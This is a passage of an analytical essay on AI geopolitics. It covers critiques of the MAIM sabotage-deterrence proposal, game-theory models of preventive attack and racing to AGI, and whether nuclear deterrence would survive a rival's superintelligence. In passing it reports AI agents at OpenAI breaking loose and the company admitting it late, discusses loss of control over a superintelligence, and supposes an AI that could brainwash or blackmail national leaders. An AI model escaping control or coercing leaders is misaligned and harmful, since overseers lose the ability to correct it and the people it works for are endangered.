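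This answers the points about retaliation, but it also means that MAD's success isn't evidence that MAIM would work. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses MAD's logic. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. The comparison with Iran isn't encouraging either, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and two wars have so far failed to end its programme.

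Timing is probably the most important difference. A state that waits under MAD keeps its threat because its submarines will still be at sea tomorrow, but a state that waits too long under MAIM may lose its threat for good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes in its model of the AGI race that once the leader has an AGI it controls, it dominates the follower in every domain, so the follower has no second strike. National leaders who believed this would have a reason to act early, on weak evidence.

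### Could a state see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that evidence of a rival's progress would ever be good enough. Counting chips and data centres would miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report it. At least a dozen American developers work on frontier models, some of them at several sites, and all of them would need watching.

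Spying can raise tensions too, because a spy checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods. The rival also has a reason to spread false information about its progress, since a project that seems far behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

A government could therefore mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real bid. False alarms could outnumber correct ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and a country's intelligence agencies flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. About two thirds of the alarms would be false, even though the agencies judged 90% of the projects correctly.

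Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. A frightened state that couldn't see what its rival was doing might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is true, but a state that had announced a policy of sabotage and prepared the means would find it easier to act on a false alarm than one that had to improvise.

They also expect inspections to improve visibility, and think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular because a state needs the threat to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could get around this by threatening something unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in, which Abecassis likens to blackmail. It could also negotiate for inspections, but the plan would then rely less on the threat of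 sabotage.

Inspectors would still have to judge what the hardware was for and how capable the models were. Rendall and colleagues note that current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They add that successful hacking can stay hidden, so a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. The replies don't seem to resolve Arnold's objection. Better monitoring could weaken it, but MAIM would need that monitoring from the start.

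### What would count as crossing the line?

Hendrycks and his co-writers draw a red line at recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. The original paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the capabilities that should cause concern.

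Abecassis thinks a line at full automation comes too late, because thousands of automated researchers might reach superintelligence before a rival could find out and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years for this stage. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both sides are guessing, and a deterrent that works only if the slower guess is right has very little margin for error.

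It is also hard to say when a developer has reached the threshold for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. If American companies automate a little more of their research each month, no single step will seem worth a war. Abecassis adds that a company could automate AI research without aiming to. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and its developer can't predict by how much. Further training, or better tools around the model, can add abilities after the main training run.

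Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example involving Russian drones. Russia doesn't know exactly what a drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

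These examples show that a vague line can deter. But a company that hands slightly more work to its AI each month, as part of ordinary business, may not realise it has reached the point a foreign government fears, whereas a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it is attacking.

If talks failed, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the first acts of sabotage to show the rival that it had gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody knows who did the sabotage, because it is difficult for sabotage to be both deniable and a clear message. If an American training run fails and the Americans can't tell whether Chinese hackers or a bug caused it, they have received no warning. If they can tell, they know whom to retaliate against.

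### How much delay would sabotage buy?

Even a state that saw the danger in time might not be able to do much about it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. Abecassis goes through the methods of attack and finds that each would probably cause only a delay:

- Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good copy.
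- Malware that destroys hardware would meet many kinds of equipment with different owners, and somebody could switch off the power before it had spread everywhere. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.
- Missiles and drones would also struggle to hit enough of the hardware.

In the strategy exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but didn't stop either.

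American hardware is spread across many data centres, which supports this view. Destroying even Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, would remove less than a tenth of American compute, though it might ruin an important training run.

Backup copies protect a trained model, but they can't replace destroyed chips. A fleet of AI researchers needs a great deal of hardware to run on, so an attacker trying to slow a recursion would probably do better to destroy chips than to corrupt a model. Delaney mentions that an attacker could more cheaply plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use those models in its weapons.

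Whether a delay is enough depends on what the attacker wants. If China only wanted to keep up, a six-month interruption could cut a nine-month American lead to three months, provided that China kept working and the United States did not sabotage it in return. Stealing the American model would also narrow the gap. But a delay may not be enough to persuade the United States not to try for superintelligence at all, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in an early critique of MAIM. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead.

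A simple calculation shows how certain the sabotage would have to be. Let *V* be the value of a successful project, *K* the cost of attempting it, *q* the probability that sabotage stops it, and *P* any further punishment that comes with the sabotage. If giving up is worth nothing, a state will go ahead whenever

(1 − q)V − qP > K

Suppose the prize is worth 100 times the resources spent trying to win it. Without further punishment, sabotage deters the attempt only if it is at least 99% certain to work. If the saboteur also threatens a punishment as large as the prize, a chance of about 50% is enough. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial toward punishment. The formula leaves out risk aversion, so a cautious government might give up at lower odds. A government that expected its rival to go ahead anyway would be harder to deter, because giving up would then mean a loss.

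Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research. It might choose safer methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they would make the race slower and perhaps safer. They don't establish the original claim that neither side would dare to try for dominance.

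Sabotage may also become less effective over time. A commenter on Delaney's review assumes that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model of a given quality by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could easily hide a project of that size.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

The RAND critics doubted that either country would carry out its threat. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would trust its intelligence enough to start a war. They also feared that each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". These two objections are compatible, because a threat that leaders would probably not carry out in a calm moment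 could still frighten both sides in a crisis.

The target of sabotage can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that under a 2018 policy, the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Sabotage by missile would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney, the United States seems to have no way of knowing that a strike with China's long-range DF-41 or DF-5B missiles is not nuclear. American leaders would have to choose a response before they knew whether the warheads were nuclear.

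Hendrycks and Khoja treat the pursuit of total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they understand the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion could change quickly, and that might help a government justify sabotage to its own people and allies. But it wouldn't make retaliation much less likely unless the sabotaged country also accepted this view, and a country is unlikely to accept it just after its data centres have been bombed.

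The threat is most believable for the least aggressive steps. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks as part of their normal work, and nuclear weapons haven't prevented such attacks in the past. But these steps would also delay a rival the least, and a nuclear-armed state would be most afraid to make the attacks that could set one back by years. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

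This is the most serious problem with MAIM. The escalation ladder doesn't solve it, because a ladder helps a state show determination but doesn't make the last steps less dangerous. Delaney thinks that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, but deterrence would already have failed by then.

### What would have to change

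Abecassis sets out seven conditions that a deterrent has to meet:

1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain the line clearly.
4. It is able to carry out its threat.
5. It is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main fault is its red line and would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of many chips in data centres. Rivals can see such large buildings going up and have months or years to object. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, so the two sides are fairly close on this point.

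The change would make the conditions on monitoring and clarity much easier to meet, and those on willingness and gain only a little easier. It would also change the threat's purpose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to let AI progress while preventing a bid for dominance, whereas Abecassis wants to prevent advanced AI altogether, even though this would delay its benefits. American companies already own data centres that an early line would probably forbid, so the threat would have to make them stop something they are already doing, which is usually harder than keeping a rival from starting.

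Abecassis also suggests adding rewards to the threats, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states can't trust such assurances. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such a promise runs into the commitment problem, and that leaders and their aims change, but they point out that the assurances don't have to be perfect. China can't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's government, so some reassurance might be enough to keep China from attacking.

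Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would hide, disperse and harden their own in case the promise failed. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient American AI industry. Both recommendations contradict MAIM's advice to keep projects exposed. Hardening protects a project from sabotage, but under MAIM it could also be taken as a sign of bad intentions and provoke an attack.

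### How faster research in 2026 affects the case

Mazarr's alternative assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no country suddenly gains control over the rest, whereas MAIM assumes it could arrive quickly. Research sped up in 2026, which makes it more plausible that a rival will feel threatened but less plausible that MAIM could keep the peace.

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any country would get far ahead, partly because China was only about six months behind. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, so a six-month lead is a larger advantage than it was. Rendall and colleagues see the role of AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. A rival that expects the pace to keep rising has more reason to act soon.

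The same development has made the proposed red line harder to use. Hendrycks and Khoja drew it between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them. AI has now apparently helped double one company's pace with people still involved, so a developer could gain much of what its rivals fear without crossing the line. Faster progress also leaves rivals less time to respond. If intelligence agencies took six months to confirm a warning, the project would have made what used to be a year's progress before anyone acted.

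Rivals' view into AI labs hasn't improved to compensate. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for the speed-up, so a foreign government would have to steal that evidence to see it. The agents at OpenAI broke loose in May, and according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the company did not begin to admit it publicly until the end of July. A rival relying on public information would have learned of the loss of control more than two months late.

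AI has also become much better at hacking. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe Anthropic's Mythos model as comparable to a national government in hacking ability. This could make sabotage easier, but organisations with access to Mythos can also use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. The country with the best models has the advantage in both attack and defence, so the country that is behind would have to attempt sabotage with worse tools, even though it has the stronger motive.

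## When would a state attack a rival's AI project?

The country that is behind in AI has the stronger motive for sabotage, but may not act on it. Several analysts have tried to work out what would make a government attack, by listing the conditions or using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Their work shows which beliefs would make an attack look sensible, and how small a change in those beliefs might be enough to prompt one.

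### The conditions for a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war. They don't argue that AGI is coming, only about what would follow politically if it did. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their analysis for RAND:

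1. What kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects.
2. How well an attack would work.
3. What an attack would cost.
4. Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

A state is most likely to attack if its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. If AI instead takes years to spread through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

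Leaders would also have to believe that force could stop the rival without setting off a general war that would be just as bad. If they believed all this, Burdette and Demelash write, "they might roll the iron dice". Leaders facing a nuclear-armed rival would find it hard to be confident of avoiding such a war, which is probably one reason the two researchers judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They reached this judgement by working through three scenarios, and they give no figure.

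They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Although a country without AGI has more to fear, a country that already had it would know that the technology worked, and might have better weapons and better defences against retaliation. If they are right, China would have reason to fear both an American attack and American dominance after losing the race.

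Clark concludes from the paper that telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems better than keeping them ignorant, but could also give them the beliefs that make an attack more likely.

### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. It combines most of these variables in one inequality, and all the numbers are invented. A state attacks if

s × q × L > r × C + k

In this formula, *q* is the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if left alone, *s* is the share of that chance an attack would remove, and *L* is the loss the state would suffer from the rival's advantage. The chance that the attack leads to nuclear war is *r*, the state's loss from that war is *C*, and *k* covers all other harm to the state from attacking, such as sanctions.

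Suppose *L* and *C* are both 100, so the government considers domination by its rival as bad as nuclear war. An attack would halve the rival's chance of success (*s* = 0.5) and carry a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war (*r* = 0.1), with no other downsides (*k* = 0).

| Chance of a decisive advantage (*q*) | Expected benefit of attacking | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Restraint |
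| 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Attack |

The government's decision changes at *q* = 0.2. Its weapons and attitude to risk are the same in both rows, which differ only in its estimate of what the rival's project will achieve.

The result also depends heavily on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If nuclear war were five times as bad as domination, the expected harm from attacking would be 50. The benefit could not exceed 50 even if the rival were certain to succeed, so the government would never attack.

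The inequality leaves out whether leaders think war is coming anyway. Those who do may attack even if they aren't very worried about AI. Suppose leaders put *q* at only 0.1, but also think there is an 8% chance of a later nuclear war with the rival and that attacking now would remove that danger. The attack then adds only two percentage points to the overall risk of nuclear war, so its expected loss falls from 10 to 2. That is less than the benefit of 5, so they attack.

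A government would have to repeat this calculation for each kind of attack. Suppose hacking cuts the rival's chance of success by only a tenth, with a 1% risk of nuclear war, while a missile strike cuts it by half, with a 30% risk. Hacking is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.1, and a missile strike once it exceeds 0.6, but a government able to do either would prefer hacking until *q* reached about 0.73. This fits the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, in which governments have been far more willing to hack nuclear-armed states than to bomb them.

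### How uncertainty about *q* and *s* changes the answer

No government knows *q*, and the two countries may estimate it very differently. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, partly through espionage, so its estimate should be roughly accurate. But if Chinese leaders share the doubts common in their country about whether language models will lead to superintelligence, they may see little reason to attack an American project, even one close to success.

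But doubt can also lead a government to attack. Suppose one group of its advisers puts *q* at 0.1, another puts it at 0.6, and the government finds them equally convincing. The average is 0.35, so the expected benefit of attacking is 17.5, which is more than the 10 it would lose by attacking. By this reasoning, the government should attack if it gives the more worried advisers more than a 20% chance of being right, so it could start a war even if it thinks they are probably overestimating the danger.

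Uncertainty about *s* could have the opposite effect. The RAND critics of MAIM whom Mazarr cites may be right that a conventional attack would achieve too little. If such an attack is equally likely to remove half of the rival's chance or only a twentieth of it, *s* averages 0.275. With *q* averaging 0.35, the benefit is 9.6, slightly less than the cost, so the government does not attack.

That figure assumes that *s* and *q* are unrelated, which they probably aren't. If the rival's project is dangerous because it has an enormous data centre, an attack would work best when the danger is greatest. The two equally likely cases are then *q* = 0.6 with *s* = 0.5, and *q* = 0.1 with *s* = 0.05, and the benefit averages 15. If the danger comes from a better algorithm that can run in many places, an attack would work worst when the danger is greatest, and the benefit averages only 4. The averages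 of *q* and *s* are the same in both situations, but the government attacks in the first and not in the second. Its spies would therefore need to report how well an attack would work, as well as how close the rival is to superintelligence.

Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out, hardening and duplicating data centres, in case AGI turns out to require vast amounts of computing. That would lower *s* once the work was finished, but it might make an attack more tempting until then. Suppose the government with the two groups of advisers knows that *s* is 0.5 and that waiting a year would show which group is right. Attacking now is worth 17.5 − 10 = 7.5. Waiting is worth 10, because the government would attack only if *q* proved to be 0.6, which would happen half the time and gain it 20. But if the rival's new defences would cut *s* to 0.25 by then, waiting is worth only 2.5, so the government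 attacks now. The chance of the rival succeeding during the year would be another reason not to wait.

Leaders might not calculate like this in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack, even if the fear were unjustified.

### When both countries choose

The inequality leaves out the rival's reactions. Root models the United States and China as responding to each other, starting with a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

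The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which building nuclear weapons costs a country 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. That country gains 1 overall, and the rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything, and each loses 1. Each country does better by building whether its rival holds back (1 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −2), so both build.

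In Root's first model, the economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the possibility of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

The last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. These dangers can make it possible for the two countries to cooperate on preventing proliferation. To see how, suppose that in the nuclear example both countries suffer an extra loss *c* if either goes ahead. The table shows one country's payoffs.

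| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −2 − *c* |
| **Go ahead** | 1 − *c* | −1 − *c* |

If *c* is greater than 1, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. But if the rival goes ahead, the country suffers *c* whatever it does, and it loses less by going ahead too. Fear of a shared catastrophe can therefore lead both countries to hold back, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

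How large that fear has to be depends on how much a country gains by rushing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI first. The winner gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and they have equal chances if they go at the same speed. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls to *x*. Accelerating alone is therefore worth an extra

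(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the shared cost *c* is larger than this. If first place were worth 100, second place 20 and *x* were 0.3, for example, the gain from rushing would be 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to make second place worth 80, the gain would be only 4, and a much smaller fear of catastrophe would be enough to make restraint stable.

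Game theorists usually expect repetition to encourage cooperation because each side can punish the other for cheating, but the game ends when AGI arrives, and the losing country may have no later round in which to punish anyone. In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, since the countries then care more about the ordinary returns from careful development. The net gain from rushing for AGI has one-nineteenth the weight of those returns at a 5% chance per round, and equal weight at a 50% chance. By this logic, the faster research of 2026 makes cooperation harder, unless leaders' fear of catastrophe has grown along with their hopes of winning.

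### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman make a different argument against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that usually support an American race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions also imply three dangers, and that the United States would have to overcome all three to benefit from winning.

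The first danger is war, because if an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race. If China did not understand, it would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. The project is unlikely to stay secret because large data centres are so visible. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage would not solve the problem, because the United States would lose its lead if China could steal the technology, and China would have more reason to attack if it could not.

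This part of the argument is more persuasive about why China would want to attack than about whether it would. In the worked example, assuming a decisive advantage raises *q* to nearly 1 but does not change *s* or *r*. China would attack if *s* were 0.5, because the benefit would be 50 and the cost 10, but not if *s* were 0.05, because the benefit would be only 5. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might expect a limited cyber or conventional attack to stay limited, since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. That is possible, but China would risk the destruction of its cities if it were wrong.

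The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that racers should consider it more likely than other people do. Losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would be terrible. Such an AI would also probably have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and rapid improvement leaves little time to develop new safety methods. This argument seems right, and it does not depend on how China responds.

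The third danger is that a few people would control the system. The company or officials in charge of it would gain the same advantage over the rest of the United States that the country had gained over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Supporters of a race often say they want to protect democracy, so this is a serious problem for them. But it may not discourage a government from racing, because leaders who expect to control the system might see their power over the rest of the country as a benefit.

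The argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage can reject much of it. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more ordinary American aim of staying ahead in technology.

### What if the rival will race anyway?

The obvious reply is that losing the race would be worse than racing, however terrible racing may be. An example in *The Manhattan Trap* supports this reply. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers any Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival will accept the 10% risk.

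The example leaves out the danger of war. If an American project had more than about an 11% chance of provoking a disastrous war, the combined risk of disaster would exceed 20%, and the United States would do better to hold back. But if China were certain to build superintelligence, holding back would guarantee disaster, and racing would be better even with a 50% chance of war.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state should race if it is sure its rival will. They argue that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, and that they need only moderate confidence in each other. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. If *t* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

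10t > 2t + (1 − t)

which means when *t* is more than one in nine. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. The result depends on how attractive mutual restraint is, however. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, a country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much less hopeful, mainly because it models a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. It finds a "suicide region" in which states rationally deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. A more severe catastrophe enlarges this region, since it doesn't slow the race. The paper also predicts that smaller AI disasters would not end the race, because the winner would still take everything. One of its proposed remedies is to share the prize, which would also reduce the gain from rushing in Abraham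 and colleagues' model.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, challenge the assumption that a state has to race if its rival does. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, the outcome depends on how far apart the countries are, how much the winner gains, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain the technology is. There are four possible situations:

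- **Safe harmony:** both countries fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.

The leader may slow down for safety even if its rival is racing, because it can still win. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning if both race and a 70% chance if it alone slows down. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. If that risk applies only when the winner has been racing, slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 4.5%, while the leader's chance of a safe victory falls only from 76.5% to 70%. Most governments should prefer slowing down in that case. A follower gains much less by slowing down, because the leader will probably win anyway.

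Roussel and colleagues describe this choice as a temporary halt, but in the model it works as a handicap that a strong leader can overcome. The result supports racing more carefully more than it supports stopping altogether. If the United States stopped for good and China raced on, the risk of catastrophe would still be 15% and China would be the only possible winner. It is also unclear whether the United States is far enough ahead to pause safely, since its lead in models is much smaller than its lead in compute.

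The argument that a state must race because its rival will is therefore sound only if the rival is racing. American leaders have little evidence that China is racing to AGI, since most specialists think it is not. Chinese leaders have more evidence that the United States is racing, because American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI.

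## Could a country that falls behind rely on its nuclear weapons?

A country that falls behind in AI could probably still rely on its nuclear weapons to prevent an invasion if it keeps adapting how it hides and delivers them. Much of the pressure to attack a rival's AI project comes from the belief that nuclear weapons will stop providing this protection. Katzke and Futerman, for example, base their warning of war on the assumption that an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless.

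### The Gulf War and North Korea

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would enable a country to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a short lead could create a similar technological gap.

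But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon builds on Schelling's point that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. If size and wealth give a country so little power over a nuclear-armed state, the economic growth that AGI might bring should not give it much more.

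Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear-armed states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country's capital much better than territory it doesn't care much about, and Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might seize such territory. AI-assisted targeting could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan.

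The leader in AI could threaten a nuclear-armed rival's survival only through at least one of the three routes that Lalwani listed: attacking the rival's nuclear weapons, defending against its missiles or disrupting its launch networks.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest submarines, as well as missile launchers that move by road. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country to find and sabotage its weapons.

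The attacker would have to destroy almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons at about the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying all the submarines (0.99^10) and a 37% chance of destroying all the launchers (0.99^100). The chance of doing both is 33%, so about two times in three, at least one submarine or launcher would survive to retaliate.

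In practice, the chances would not be independent, since one wrong assumption about the sensors could let a whole fleet survive. An attacker could not discover such a mistake in advance, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy. Fearon therefore doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. He also cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer, including a quantum one.

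The defender can make the search harder still. Decoys multiply the number of targets, and no AI can predict a patrol route that a commander picks by tossing a coin. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. (Aschenbrenner's drones might still reach a lake, if anyone could build them.)

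### Missile defence

A first strike doesn't have to destroy every enemy weapon if missile defences can stop the rest. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%.

Even a defence that stopped each nuclear warhead with 99% probability would be inadequate. It would have only a 13% chance of stopping all of a single submarine's 200 warheads (0.99^200). It would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95% to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

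A first strike and a missile defence are more dangerous together than separately. If a strike destroyed 99% of China's roughly 620 warheads, about six would be left, and the same defence would have a 94% chance of stopping all six. Fearon mostly treats the two as separate problems, so he may somewhat underrate the danger. But the attacker would risk losing cities unless two enormous systems both worked almost perfectly on their first real use.

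Here too the defender has many options. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can change course unpredictably. A state could also avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that states could smuggle small nuclear bombs into a rival's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, and keep them there. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

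Some of these remedies would themselves be dangerous. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities might well interpret it as the start of an attack.

### Disrupting command and control

Hacking looks like the easiest way to overcome a nuclear deterrent, because an attacker with good enough software might not need thousands of new sensors or interceptors. Aschenbrenner mentions superhuman hacking that could shut down a rival's armed forces, and an unknown way of "remotely deactivating all the nukes".

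Nuclear systems are already largely air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon thinks governments could enforce this separation much more strictly. Submarines and mobile launchers still need to receive orders by radio, but strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect those messages. If each code is truly random, secret and used only once, even unlimited computing power cannot recover the message. Crews could also load a missile's target before launch so that the missile would need no further contact.

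Cutting communications would probably only give the attacker more time. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons, or overthrow the government, before the defender repaired the network. Destroying the weapons would require finding the submarines, although the attacker would no longer have to hit everything at once.

The people in the system may be the weakest point. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but says nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in that case. He objects to arguments that assume AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against every such power. This objection is fair, but it does not show that an AI could never brainwash or blackmail leaders.

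### Could the defender adapt in time?

Fearon answers each new threat with a countermeasure, so he assumes that the defender has time to build it. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about the speed of invention than about any single weapon, and that speed could leave the defender too little time. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and that a few months could be enough if an intelligence explosion were rapid.

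Fearon replies that even with a brilliant weapon design, somebody still has to build the factories, test the product and train the forces, and the people involved will disagree about thousands of small decisions. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, expects widespread military use to take more than a few years after AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner thinks robots would do much of this work, but nobody has yet built an automated industry on anything like the scale he describes.

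Delays in production should usually help the defender. An attacker must build sensors across whole oceans or a vast number of interceptors, while the defender can begin with decoys, better codes and more movement, none of which requires AGI. Software is the main exception, because an attacker can use a new hacking tool as soon as it works. A sudden lead would therefore threaten command networks first, and the damage to them is likely to be temporary.

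On present evidence, Fearon has the better argument. But it depends on governments looking after their arsenals, and it would be much weaker if AI could design, build and deploy new weapons faster than a rival could notice them.

### Why a mistaken fear is dangerous

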